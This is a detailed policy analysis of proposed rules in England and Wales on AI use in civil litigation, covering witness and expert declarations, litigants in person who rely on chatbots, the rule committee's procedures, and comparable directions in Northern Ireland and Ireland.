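A chatbot helping a tenant without a lawyer might cite a housing case that does not exist. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) says that chatbots may be the only help some litigants receive, and that litigants rarely have the skills to verify what they are told and may not know that chatbots make mistakes. Public chatbots do not take their answers from authoritative databases, as the guidance also explains, but the tenant may well assume that they do.

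If a solicitor had cited the case, the court could refer them to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, whereas the tenant has no regulator. The court can still make her pay costs or strike out her claim, but either could be a heavy punishment for an honest mistake about one citation when her flat really is damp. Contempt proceedings are for people who knowingly mislead the court. A strict rule would therefore hurt the people with the fewest alternatives, while a lenient one would leave judges and opponents to find the errors.

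The working group pointed out in February that this is partly an old problem. Even scrupulous litigants in person sometimes get the law wrong, and judges know not to rely on their legal submissions as they would on a lawyer's. But the documents now look different. A rambling letter made judges cautious, but a neat skeleton argument with numbered paragraphs does not. Sir Colin Birss has raised a more serious version of this problem, that AI could mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. The court may need to have somebody else conduct the case for such a person, and it might not notice the need if the documents all seem lucid.

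### What is known about AI-drafted claims

Individual cases show both benefits and risks when people without lawyers use AI. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE over a defunct electricity meter. In November a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI legal research tool, according to *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026). But another judge issued a warning about AI after a litigant in person filed a 300-page skeleton argument in September.

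In his February 2026 speech *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos said that "almost every individual litigant in person and small business" now used AI, and that they turned first to ChatGPT or Copilot rather than a lawyer, the Law Gazette reported. He also predicted a dramatic increase in civil, family and tribunal claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. He later suggested that a recent increase in County Court claims "may be because" people and businesses were using AI to write them.

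There were 571,250 new County Court claims between April and June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since the present statistics began in 2009, as Rose reported in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). But the Ministry of Justice thought that claims over parking on private land were the likely cause. The figures support this explanation, since claims worth less than £500 rose by 21% to 245,000, and that increase of roughly 42,000 was about three quarters of the whole rise. Parking companies bring small claims in bulk and do not need a chatbot to write them, though some may use AI to process them.

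The figures do not rule out an effect from AI, because a few thousand extra claims by litigants in person would barely show in a total of this size. Those claims could still take up a lot of judges' time, because a claim that both sides contest with long AI-drafted documents is far more work than a default judgment, which a claimant can obtain when the defendant fails to respond. Default judgments made up 94% of the 368,000 judgments in the same quarter.

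Judicial review, in which people challenge decisions by public bodies, may provide better evidence. Applications rose by 42% to 1,328, and those outside immigration and crime reached their highest level since 2007. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reported that AI was producing long and often meritless challenges in landlord and tenant disputes, planning objections and judicial reviews of infrastructure projects. Property lawyers see these documents first-hand, but they often act for the landlord or developer on the other side, which is a reason for some caution about their view of the merits. The rise in judicial reviews could also have causes other than AI.

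To measure AI use in the United States, Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI generated lawsuits* (2026). A critique from Georgetown Law called detection software a "suspect research method" and objected to describing self-represented people as a burden when they were using the one resource they could afford.

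Even if the detector is accurate, 18% is far below "almost every" litigant. Both claims could be true, since many people ask a chatbot for advice and then write the document themselves, and England may differ from America. But the gap matters for policy, because asking which litigants used AI to draft makes sense if 18% did and is hardly worthwhile if nearly all did.

None of this shows whether litigants do better or worse with AI. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that people were measuring AI's efficiency in the justice system but not whether it helped anyone deal with a legal problem. The CJC will have to write guidance without that evidence unless it collects some itself. It could start by comparing the outcomes of a sample of claims in which litigants say how they used AI.

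### Birss's page limit

Birss, who was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls on 1 November, proposed a partial solution at a conference of legal regulators about a month before the final report came out. Litigants would have perhaps five pages to explain their case and could attach as many exhibits as they liked. He called this "incredibly simple", according to Rose's *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (2026). The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some of the Business and Property Courts already limit the length of documents. He saw no obvious reason why the lower courts should not, and said, "I propose to do it." The limit is his own idea and is not among the reported recommendations of the working group he chaired.

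Birss thought a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but accepted that many litigants who use AI would never see a lawyer. AI gave them something "better than what they had before", and they often explained their case more clearly and made more relevant points. The trouble was mostly volume, which a page limit restricts directly. A judge can also enforce a page limit without finding out who used AI.

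One objection to a page limit is that writing briefly is a skill, and a person with no legal training may not know which five pages matter. The tenant might leave out the date she first told the landlord about the damp, which could decide how much she recovers. A limit might also lead more people to use AI to shorten their documents, but AI does this fairly well, and Birss thought it safe for summarising text that the user already knows.

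Unlimited exhibits are a bigger weakness, because the litigant with the 300-page skeleton argument could file five pages and attach the other 295 as exhibits. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit exhibits to documents that existed before the dispute reached court, or at least exclude further argument. Judges would also need the power to allow more pages, since a dispute over years of building work may not fit into five. A five-page document could still contain errors, including several invented cases, but the judge could at least check all the cases in a morning.

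It would be unfair to apply the limit only to people without lawyers. Birss's comparison with the higher courts, where the limits apply to professional advocates, suggests that the limit should apply to everyone.

Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, preferred a financial deterrent. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that he urged judges to use costs orders against "AI slop" litigation because AI had changed the economics of suing people. He is right that a claim which costs nothing to draft can cost the defendant thousands to answer. But costs orders come after most of the work is done, and they do little to deter someone with no money. They are also a weaker deterrent in the small claims track, the simplified procedure for low-value cases, where a losing party normally pays very little of the winner's legal costs unless they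 behaved unreasonably. A page limit would work sooner and deter fewer people with good claims.

### Should litigants in person have to declare AI use?

In February the working group suggested such a declaration as a possible warning to the court, without reaching a view.

The warning would be more useful in the tenant's document than in a lawyer's. A judge who reads a solicitor's skeleton argument can assume that a regulated person has checked it, but no one is required to check hers. With the warning, her opponent could look up her cases before either side spends money responding to them. If the question were on the court's forms, people who will never read a practice direction would see it. The form could also include a note next to the box that chatbots sometimes invent cases, with details of where to look one up for free.

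However, the declaration is useful only if people give different answers. If Vos is right, nearly everyone would tick "yes", and judges would soon stop noticing. Some people would answer "no" without realising that a search engine's summary counts as AI. Others would lie for fear that the judge would think less of their case, and that fear might be justified. It would also be odd to require a declaration from a tenant when her landlord's barrister could use the same chatbot without mentioning it.

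Judges can already deal with much of this at a hearing. Their guidance advises them to ask about AI if they suspect a litigant has used it, find out what checks the litigant has made, and explain that the litigant is responsible for what they put before the court. This approach is humane and quite practical, but it depends on the judge suspecting that AI was used, and the questions come late if they wait until the hearing.

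As with lawyers, it would probably be better to ask litigants what they have checked than whether they used AI. A litigant who cites a case could confirm that they have found it, read it and attached a copy or a link. Most small claims cite no cases, so most people would have nothing to confirm. The requirement would help the tenant, who would discover that her case was invented when she could not find it. It would not catch a chatbot's misdescription of a real case or its exaggeration of the damp. Northern Ireland has gone further and given litigants in person the same duties as lawyers.

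### Would the witness declaration apply to them?

The tenant's case will depend mainly on her own evidence. If she also has the chatbot draft her witness statement, then corrects two dates and signs it, would she have to declare, like other witnesses of fact, that AI had not "generated or influenced its substantive content"?

On an ordinary reading, she would be covered, because she is a witness of fact describing what she saw in her own flat, and the reported recommendation makes no exception for witnesses who are also parties. The February version could not have covered her, because a lawyer had to make it, but in the October version the witness does. PD 57AC also applies to parties whether or not they have a lawyer.

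But the same report left litigants in person to separate work, so it seems unlikely that the group settled the most important part of that question in passing. The wording reported by Legal Futures and Carolino does not resolve this, so the rule committee will have to decide.

If the declaration applies to her, she cannot truthfully sign it, and the court might refuse to admit her statement. She could write another without help, but she used the chatbot because she found writing one hard. If the declaration does not apply, a chatbot may write most of her statement, while her landlord's employees must keep AI out of theirs about the same damp wall. The judge would then have to compare accounts prepared under different rules. Neither result is attractive, but the first is worse because the judge might have no statement from her to consider. In the second, the judge can at least allow for the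 chatbot's polish.

Under rule 27.2 of the CPR, most of Part 32, including its formal requirements for witness statements, does not apply to small claims. If the new declaration became part of the Part 32 regime, the tenant might have to make it in a larger claim but not in a small one. A freestanding practice direction would have to state whether it covers small claims.

The committee could let litigants in person describe how they used AI, as experts would, instead of promising that they did not use it. The tenant might write, "I told a chatbot what happened and it put my account in order. I have read every sentence and it is what I remember." She should also keep what she originally typed, so that if the landlord's barrister suggests that the chatbot invented the smell of mould, she can show the judge that she mentioned it first.

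## Who can make the practice direction and how far it has got

The rule committee will have to settle most of the wording that the working group left open, but it cannot bring a practice direction into force on its own. Carolino refers to a practice direction "issued by" the committee, as the press often does, but in law a senior judge makes a practice direction and a government minister has to agree to it. By the start of December 2026, the proposal was with the committee, and the legal press had reported no draft, consultation or start date.

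### Who advises, who drafts and who decides

The Civil Procedure Act 1997 created the Civil Justice Council (CJC) and the rule committee. Under section 6, the CJC can refer proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor and the committee, but neither has to accept them.

The committee's own power, under sections 1 and 2, is to make the Civil Procedure Rules. It must aim for a civil justice system that is accessible, fair and efficient, and for rules that are simple and simply expressed. Before making a rule, it must consult whoever it considers appropriate. Its members sign the rules and send them to the Lord Chancellor, who can allow or disallow them. If allowed, the rules go into a statutory instrument, a form of delegated legislation that either House of Parliament can annul. The Lord Chancellor can also require the committee to make rules for a stated purpose, and could use this power to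 force faster action on AI.

Practice directions are made differently, without Parliament's involvement. Under section 5 of the 1997 Act and Part 1 of Schedule 2 to the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, can make them or nominate another judge to do so. For civil procedure, the nominee is normally the Master of the Rolls. The Lord Chancellor must agree to the nomination and to each direction, and a junior justice minister usually signs on the Lord Chancellor's behalf.

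The Lord Chancellor's agreement isn't needed for parts of a practice direction that give guidance on applying or interpreting the law, or on making judicial decisions, because a minister should not be able to veto what judges say about the law. Some of the proposed text might qualify, such as a passage explaining when courts have made lawyers pay wasted costs, but a requirement that witnesses sign a declaration would not. In practice the judge and the minister would probably approve the whole document together, since nobody gains much from splitting it.

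The Civil Procedure Rule Committee nevertheless does most of the work on practice directions. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* covers practice directions as well as rules, and the committee votes on the text of both. On 5 June 2026 it approved new rules on anti-social behaviour and the practice direction that supplements them (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2026). It also agreed in principle to let people use two online claims services for cases involving the Crown. That change needed only a practice direction, and the minutes made it "subject to MR [Master of the Rolls] and Ministerial availability and approval". After the committee approves a practice direction, the Master of the Rolls and a minister still have to sign it.

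### What a practice direction can and cannot do

In *Bovale v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a judge can adapt the procedure in the case being heard, but that changing it for a whole class of cases requires the process in section 5. A High Court judge hearing a planning challenge had laid down a new procedure for future challenges of the same kind, which would have required more from the government's lawyers than the existing practice direction did. The Court of Appeal held that the judge could not do this.

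After *Bovale*, a judge who finds an invented case in a skeleton argument can order both sides in that dispute to certify that they have checked their citations, but cannot impose the same requirement on all future litigants. The head of a specialist court also cannot make a general direction on AI without the approval of the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice. Birss would likewise need a rule or a practice direction to introduce his page limit.

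A properly made practice direction can have drastic effects. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, PD 51Z halted almost all claims for the possession of homes and other property for 90 days. The Court of Appeal upheld it a few weeks later in *Arkin v Marshall*. By comparison, asking a witness to sign an extra sentence is a modest use of the power. The committee could put the declaration into PD 32 without changing a rule, because rule 32.8 already says that a witness statement must comply with PD 32.

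A practice direction cannot contradict a rule or an Act of Parliament, which limits how the committee could fill some gaps in the proposal. For example, the committee might want to protect an expert's conversations with a chatbot as Part 35 protects the documents containing an expert's instructions. That protection is in a rule (35.10), so extending it would probably need another rule.

Even a rule might not be enough if it took away a right that the general law protects. In *General Mediterranean Holdings v Patel* (1999), the High Court held that one of the original Civil Procedure Rules was invalid because it let judges order lawyers to reveal privileged documents when the court was considering a wasted costs order. The 1997 Act allowed the committee to regulate procedure but not to override privilege. A rule that made parties hand over the prompts their lawyers gave to an AI system might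 be invalid for the same reason.

A practice direction also could not create a new kind of contempt, though it could put the AI declaration inside the witness statement, where the existing rule on false statements would apply to it. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee discussed this limit in June 2026 in connection with the Law Commission's review of contempt. It said it was confident of its authority over all civil practice and procedure, including contempt proceedings, but thought a separate power would be helpful if the Law Commission's recommendations went beyond procedure into substantive law.

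The practice direction would also cover fewer cases over time. A separate body, the Online Procedure Rule Committee, is writing rules for claims that people bring and conduct online. Online money claims and damages claims still run under pilot practice directions attached to the CPR. At the annual open meeting of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) on 8 May, Vos described a joint working group examining how to move these claims to the online rules in time. Possession claims are also to move gradually. Many people who sue without a lawyer use the online services, so a practice direction under the CPR might eventually not apply to the claim of the tenant with the damp flat. Unless the online committee adopted matching provisions, a witness might have to make a declaration in one money claim but not in another of the same size.

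### What each recommendation needs

Carolino, Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer describe the final report's 15 recommendations by subject, without numbering them. The table groups the recommendations they report by the kind of action each one needs.

| What it needs | What the working group recommended | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| A new practice direction | A functional, risk-based approach; one statement of lawyers' existing duties; guidance on sanctions and on preparing witness statements; the declaration for witnesses of fact | The rule committee drafts it, the Master of the Rolls gives it and the Lord Chancellor agrees |
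| An addition to that practice direction, after a separate review | Guidance on AI in disclosure | The Disclosure Review Working Group first, then the same three |
| A change to the CPR | The declaration for experts | The rule committee and the Lord Chancellor |
| Revised guidance | New advice on AI for experts | The CJC, which wrote the existing guidance |
| Action by regulators | Exploring joint guidance for lawyers; covering responsible AI use in training | The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Bar Standards Board, the Legal Services Board and other regulators |
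| More work by the CJC | Deciding how to treat litigants in person who use AI | The CJC with the rule committee, which would then revise the practice direction if necessary |
| No new rule | No general declaration for pleadings and arguments; no general duty on lawyers to name their tools; no need for permission to use AI; nothing new for statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves | Nobody |

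The change for experts might not require a rule amendment. Carolino reports that the group recommended amending the CPR, but lawyers often use "CPR" to mean the rules and practice directions together. Rule 35.10 already requires an expert's report to comply with PD 35, which contains the expert's statement of truth. Adding the AI declaration to PD 35 would avoid a statutory instrument and the wait for Parliament. A rule change would make sense if the committee also wanted to settle what happens to the expert's prompts and drafts.

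The regulators can act first because they need nothing from the committee or the Master of the Rolls. A regulator generally needs the Legal Services Board's approval to change its binding rules for lawyers, but not to issue guidance, which gives regulators a reason to start with guidance. The Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board both had their own AI projects in 2026, and if they finish these separately, they may find it harder to agree on joint guidance.

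The decisions in the last row of the table would leave the law as it is. The committee doesn't have to follow them or any of the others. For example, it could add the certificate of checked citations that the Bar Council suggested as a fallback, or the limited declarations that the Law Society wanted. That would reopen an argument the CJC has just finished, and the committee would need a good reason, but the 1997 Act doesn't prevent it.

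### From sub-committee to commencement

A proposal first has to get onto the committee's programme. Lady Justice Cockerill, the Deputy Head of Civil Justice, told the open meeting in May that the committee sets its priorities by considering how urgent a problem is, how much injustice it might cause, how much difficulty it creates in practice and whether there is a "political imperative". AI meets the first three criteria reasonably well, since courts keep finding false citations and doubtful statements. However, the working group's main new requirement is for witnesses, and the courts have dealt with the known cases, such as *Godwin*, using their existing powers.

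In May, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) listed "possible future work" in response to the CJC's consultation on AI, together with potential work on the limits that decide which track a County Court claim follows. The minutes describe "a potentially large project for the CPRC, albeit not imminent", but it is unclear whether that remark covers AI or only the track limits. The June meeting had no item on AI, which is unsurprising because the working group was still considering the consultation responses.

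Once a proposal is on the programme, a small sub-committee usually prepares the text and can bring in outside members with relevant experience. The sub-committee on whiplash claims, for instance, has one solicitor to represent the claimants' perspective and one for the defendants'. A sub-committee on AI could likewise bring in a witness's solicitor and an expert. It could also draw on the working group's knowledge through John Cuss, whom the Civil Justice Council (CJC) lists as a member of the group and who is also the CJC's link member on the rule committee, with observer status.

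The full committee then discusses the draft, often more than once. It considered court procedure for respect orders, a new measure against anti-social behaviour, in March, May and June 2026. Members asked detailed questions about who would deliver papers to whom, which courts would hear applications and what forms people would need. An AI declaration would raise similar questions, such as whether it goes above or below the statement of truth, whether witnesses make it again when they correct a date, and what a court office should do with a statement that lacks the declaration.

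Members will also have to decide how much detail to include. At the May meeting Mr Justice Pepperall described this problem in Part 36, the rules on settlement offers, which he had rewritten in 2015. Short rules that state general principles are easy to read, but they leave gaps for court decisions to fill, and people without lawyers struggle to find those decisions. Detailed rules give more answers but become long and complicated, and he called it "a fool's errand" to try to anticipate every situation. The case for explaining the word "influenced" in detail is fairly strong, because witnesses have to sign the declaration and cannot wait for an appeal court to decide what the word means.

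The committee often consults the public on larger changes. For six weeks from 11 May 2026, it consulted on letting judges decide small claims on paper without the parties' consent. Nobody has yet formally asked the public about a declaration that witnesses, rather than lawyers, would sign. The people who responded to the CJC's consultation in the spring might have had quite different things to say about it. A short consultation on the actual text would be worth the delay, although the committee might think a second consultation on AI unnecessary after the CJC's.

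After approval, government lawyers finish the drafting and collect the signatures. Most changes take effect on one of two common commencement dates each year, in April and October. The committee expected to publish the instruments taking effect on 1 October 2026 on or soon after 15 July, when the statutory instrument was due to go before Parliament. Urgent or self-contained practice directions can come out separately at other times.

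Leaving the same interval before 6 April 2027 would mean publishing the AI practice direction around 18 January. That looks too soon for a text that still needs a sub-committee, at least one full discussion and probably a consultation. October 2027 is more realistic. The committee would need to approve the text by about June, so a six-week consultation would have to start by April at the latest. The sub-committee would therefore need a draft in the first few months of the year. That is achievable only if the committee gives AI some priority over other work that people are waiting for.

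### How long earlier reports took

The CJC's earlier reports suggest that even October 2027 may be optimistic. The committee's minutes for 2026 mention three that had reached different stages.

| CJC report | Final report published | Position in the 2026 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | May 2023 | A pilot began in April 2025, and the committee agreed to extend it nationally from October 2026 |
| Pre-action protocols | In two parts, August 2023 and November 2024 | Still under consideration in May 2026 |
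| Enforcement | April 2025 | A sub-committee was finalising amendments in June 2026 |

The costs report led to a simpler way of budgeting for legal costs, in which parties estimate what a case will cost and a judge can control the spending. The first pilot took 23 months to start and covered only certain business and property cases, at first in London, Manchester and Leeds. In October 2025 a senior judge in the north of England proposed adding Liverpool and Newcastle, and the committee was wary of expanding too quickly. By December it had agreed in principle to consider a national scheme, and it approved one in June 2026 after consulting the judges responsible. If the AI practice direction took as long as the first pilot, it would start around October 2028.

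Pre-action protocols set out what people should do before they start a claim, such as exchanging letters and considering mediation. Three questions at the May meeting were about what had happened to the CJC's proposals on these protocols. Vos replied that the committee had to consider the protocols alongside the new online rules, and that "where changes can be made they are being made". The committee revised the protocol for housing conditions in June, and the sub-committee took care to respect the CJC's findings. But the immediate reason for the revision was Awaab's Law, new legislation on hazards in social housing. This suggests that a CJC report can stay on the list for years until some other event makes the committee return to the subject.

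Government priorities have moved much faster. The housing protocol came to the committee in February 2026 and again in March, and went to the Master of the Rolls for approval after the June meeting. The committee also approved extensive changes for the new Business and Property Division of the High Court within about three months of seeing most of the drafts, while other people reviewed about 120 court forms. The committee can evidently work quickly, but it is slower when a proposal comes from an advisory body and no minister, Act of Parliament or senior judge has set a deadline.

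The AI proposal has some advantages over the earlier reports. It is fairly narrow, needs no new computer system and can mostly avoid Parliament, because the AI declarations don't need an Act. Briggs (2026), the Supreme Court judge whose report led to the online rules, recalled in a speech that it took six years for Parliament just to pass the Act needed for an online rule committee. The declarations also involve much less money than the rules on costs, so fewer organised interests are likely to fight over them.

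### A pilot as a quicker route

The committee could try the declarations for a limited period before making them permanent. Part 51 of the CPR allows pilot schemes, and Briggs noted that the courts often introduced new digital procedures through them. At the May meeting, Cockerill said a pilot was attractive because the committee can revise it as it learns how the scheme works, without making formal rule changes or following the parliamentary timetable. A pilot can also apply only in some courts.

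The declaration for witnesses would suit a pilot well. After a year, the committee would see from real statements which uses of AI caused problems, and could then narrow the wording. The Business and Property Courts would be an obvious place to start because PD 57AC already requires witnesses and lawyers to sign extra statements about how they prepared the evidence. But those courts hear few small claims, so a pilot there would reveal little about ordinary witnesses who use free chatbots on their phones.

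Pilots also tend to last. The committee agreed in June to extend the damages claims pilot until April 2027, and the digital pilots have been in place for some years, according to the minutes. It was also considering whether to extend a little-used three-year pilot on capping costs in patent cases. In May it had reported plans to review how Part 51 works and to give officials better guidance on proposing pilots. An AI pilot would need a fixed end date and some agreement about what would count as success.

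Someone would also have to collect the evidence. When a member of the public asked in May whether the committee checks that its changes save money, Cockerill replied that government policy teams, rather than the committee, lead on monitoring and evaluation. In June the committee acknowledged that data on the costs pilot would be hard to collect, and thought that user feedback would probably be the most useful measure. User feedback would be a poor way to judge the AI declarations, because lawyers could report how much time the forms took but would rarely know whether a witness on the other side had signed a false one. A better pilot would check a random sample of statements against the interview notes, with the parties' consent, or at least count how often judges and opponents raised AI at trial.

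Guidance in the courts' own guides would be quicker still. The committee isn't responsible for these guides, which explain practice in particular courts. In May it heard that the government had dropped a proposed rule on which judges should hear certain planning appeals, and planned to have the Court of Appeal's guide explain the existing practice instead. The guides for business and property cases need revising to reflect the new division. The revised guides could include advice on keeping first drafts and interview recordings, without waiting for anyone to draft a declaration. The advice would have less force than a practice direction, but most commercial lawyers would follow it.

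### Birss as Master of the Rolls

Sir Colin Birss, who led the working group that recommended the practice direction, was due to become Master of the Rolls on 1 November, three days after the group's report came out. The Master of the Rolls chairs the CJC and, according to the minutes of the rule committee's May meeting, also chairs that committee by statute. As the Lord Chief Justice's usual nominee, he would also give the practice direction. He would therefore have unusual influence over the proposal, since he could help get it onto the committee's programme, take part in settling the text and sign the final version.

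This should help the proposal. Birss knows the rule committee well, because he was Deputy Head of Civil Justice before Cockerill. He also seems to want the courts to deal with AI rather than avoid it. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reported his view that AI had "potentially transformative implications for justice". Vos was also enthusiastic about AI, so the change of office is unlikely to make the senior judiciary more hostile to AI or to the report.

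Birss cannot act alone, which weakens the objection that the same judge should not propose a measure and then approve it. The committee has other judges, barristers, solicitors and members from the advice sector, and it regularly sends drafts back for more work. The Lord Chancellor must also agree. In practice, the Master of the Rolls also leaves much of the committee's business to the deputy. Vos opened the May meeting, left for other work and came back for the public questions, and Cockerill chaired the June meeting without him. Still, a committee whose chair wrote the proposal may be less inclined to ask whether the declaration should exist. That is another reason to publish a draft for comment, since outsiders would not hesitate to ask.

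Birss's page limit could also take up time the committee needs for the declarations. The committee might sensibly consider the limit alongside the CJC's urgent work on litigants in person, but adopting the declarations first would be quicker than waiting to deal with everything together.

### Events since 29 October

Vos welcomed the report when it came out, in what must have been one of his last statements as Master of the Rolls. Local Government Lawyer reported that he called it "a proportionate, risk-based approach" that kept professional responsibility and added "targeted safeguards where they are needed". His praise was to be expected, since he chaired the body that published the report. It did not commit his successor or the Lord Chancellor to anything.

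The clearest sign of judicial support since then came on 6 November, when, according to So, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith advised experts to start telling the court about their use of AI without waiting for a rule. Her advice may reduce the pressure on the committee to hurry, at least for experts. If most of them follow it, the practice direction will largely confirm what they already do. Witnesses of fact, however, do not go to professional conferences, and solicitors have no approved wording to give them.

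On 1 December the barrister Keers wrote that the CJC's recommendations were "now with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee". His article, *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, discussed the direction that Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice had signed eight days earlier. He pointed out that it was in place before any equivalent in England and Wales. That may put some pressure on the committee, although it does not have to match Northern Ireland's timetable.

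The committee's minutes will make clearer what it did with the proposal in the autumn. It usually meets on a Friday near the beginning of the month, which would put the first meeting after the report in early November and the next in early December. It approves the minutes of each meeting at the following one and then publishes them. LexisNexis' *Civil Procedure Rule Committee* (2025), which summarises the meeting of 9 May 2025, came out five weeks later, on 13 June. If the timing is similar, minutes of a November 2026 meeting would appear around the middle of December. Minutes of a December meeting could take until February, because the committee's next recorded meeting after 5 December 2025 was on 6 February 2026.

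The minutes may not include the draft. LexisNexis noted that the committee had stopped distributing background papers with the minutes, so readers might learn that a sub-committee had produced a text without being able to see it. The most useful entries for solicitors who want to know what a witness will have to sign would be the names of a sub-committee's members, a decision to consult or a target date. The committee announces its public consultations on its web page, where anyone can sign up for email alerts.

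## How Northern Ireland, Ireland and New South Wales have regulated the same documents

The rule committee can draw on existing rules from courts in Northern Ireland, the Republic of Ireland and the Australian state of New South Wales, which cover the use of AI in legal arguments, witness statements and expert reports. Like the English proposal, all three sets of rules are stricter about witnesses than about lawyers' own documents. They differ from the proposal mainly on experts, people without lawyers and what should happen when somebody finds a mistake.

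### Northern Ireland's Practice Direction 06/2026

Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom but has its own courts. Its Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, signed Practice Direction 06/2026 on 23 November 2026, 25 days after the Civil Justice Council (CJC) published its final report. The direction takes effect on 6 January 2027 and will apply to civil cases from the magistrates' courts up to the Court of Appeal, including cases already under way, according to Keers.

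The rules on AI declarations do not cover tribunals, so an employee might have to make one in a County Court claim but not in a tribunal claim about the same job. *AI in employment disputes*, a note by the law firm Tughans, describes two recent cases in Northern Ireland's industrial tribunals about the use of AI to help prepare witness statements.

Irish Legal News' *NI: Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction* reported that the Northern Ireland direction binds lawyers, parties with or without lawyers, witnesses, experts and anyone else who prepares or submits material for a case. That last group would include an unnamed helper like the one suspected in *Taiwo*, whom a rule covering only the named lawyer would miss. Whoever "signs, files, verifies, adopts or relies upon" the material is responsible for it, whether or not AI was used.

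Before anyone relies on material that AI wholly or partly generated, a person must review and verify it independently. Checking it with another AI system is not enough. If a barrister has one chatbot draft a skeleton argument and asks a second whether the cases in it are real, the second may also produce a plausible answer without looking anything up. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* warns that AI tools may "confirm something is true when it is not".

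In Northern Ireland, witnesses and experts must make declarations about AI, while people who prepare pleadings and submissions have express duties to verify them instead. The English proposal makes the same division, but the CJC wants the practice direction to restate duties that lawyers already have, whereas Northern Ireland's version includes a specific duty to check AI output, which a judge can cite when somebody breaches it.

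The court can also order a party, witness, expert or lawyer to state whether they used AI, how and how much they used it, and whether anyone verified the results. It must consider the information necessary for deciding the case fairly or for the proper administration of justice. Judges in England and Wales can already ask such questions, but only their own guidance mentions this. One weakness of the English witness declaration is that a witness may not know a solicitor's summary came from AI. The power would help with this because a judge in Belfast could ask the solicitor. But the judge first needs some reason to ask, as with the judicial guidance in England.

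If people do not comply, the court may reject their documents, exclude their evidence or order them to pay costs. It can also make a wasted costs order or refer a professional to their regulator. Nobody may put fabricated or deepfake material before the court. The CJC working group's remit does not cover such material.

### Keers's criticism

Keers welcomes much of the direction. It does not ban AI or make people ask permission to use it, and it allows that AI may make litigation cheaper and more accessible. He is concerned about how it distributes the new duties. Lawyers have verification duties, but witnesses and experts have to make the formal declarations. Litigants in person must check their documents as thoroughly as a lawyer would, though they may not have "the same means" to do so. He wants clearer rules and practical support.

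The first point is true but less serious than it sounds, because responsibility extends to anyone who files or relies on material. A solicitor who files a witness statement therefore shares responsibility for it with the witness. The witness is still more exposed, because only the witness signs a declaration that could turn out to be false. The simplest remedy would be for the lawyer also to sign a declaration about how the firm prepared the statement, as suggested earlier for England.

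His point about litigants in person is much stronger. If the tenant with the damp flat lived in Belfast, she could probably find out whether the case her chatbot cited exists, but she would have more trouble telling whether it supports her claim. The sanctions are also unequal in practice. When a solicitor fails to check a citation, the court can make the solicitor pay and let the client's case continue. If the court rejects the tenant's document or excludes her evidence, she may lose the claim.

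This does not justify giving her a weaker duty. A false citation wastes just as much of other people's time whoever makes it, and judges have discretion over sanctions, so they can consider her circumstances. But that discretion does not help someone who reads the direction and is scared into giving up a chatbot that was helping them.

The Supreme Court of Ireland's guidance is one example of practical support for everyone who uses AI in court proceedings, including people who represent themselves and those who help them. It lists three checks: getting a copy of every case, law or other source in the document, making sure that each one is real, and comparing it with what the document claims it says. The guidance also explains the technical terms and sets out the declaration that witnesses must make. Most people could follow it without reading a practice direction, and the courts in Belfast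 and London could produce something similar within weeks.

### Ireland's HC 142

The Irish rules grew out of a defamation case, *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026). According to *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Irish Court of Appeal refused to strike out the claim partly because the defendant had relied on AI-generated material that cited non-existent authorities. The court also laid down guidelines, and Mondaq's legal commentary *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* interpreted them as requiring lawyers and lay litigants to tell the court and the other parties when they have used AI for research.

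The High Court did not keep that general duty in its own rules. On 29 July 2026 its President, Mr Justice David Barniville, issued Practice Direction HC 142, which adopts most of the *Guerin* guidelines but requires a party to declare AI use in an ordinary court document only if the court directs it. Irish judges had considered the rule that the CJC's working group rejected, and within months they had moved close to the group's position. This supports the group only modestly, because there was hardly time to see whether the stricter guideline would fail.

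HC 142 took effect on 1 September for documents prepared after that date, even in older cases. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced it together with CA 16, the matching direction for the Court of Appeal. Keers notes that the Circuit Court's direction, CC 34, also applies to criminal proceedings.

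As in Northern Ireland, a person must control the checking and cannot leave it to another generative AI tool. McCann FitzGerald explains that the user must make sure the content is current, complete, accurate and relevant. But HC 142 lets people check against original source material held inside an AI tool. The exception is sensible because legal databases increasingly have AI built in. A lawyer who opens a judgment in one of them and reads it has checked the citation, even if AI found the case. The rule committee should copy the exception if it adopts a duty of human verification.

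HC 142 also has a procedure for mistakes. A party who notices a possible inaccuracy in the other side's document, whether or not AI caused it, should first raise it with the other side, and then with the court if they do not respond properly within a reasonable time. A party who finds an error in their own document must tell everyone without delay, explain it, and supply a corrected copy and one with the changes marked. The party who made the error normally pays the costs of this.

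Under a rule like this, the dismissive reply to the council's solicitor in *Ayinde* would itself have been a breach, and the council would have had a clear next step. Such a procedure does not appear in any of the press accounts of the CJC's final report. It would be easy to add and would avoid any argument over what counts as AI.

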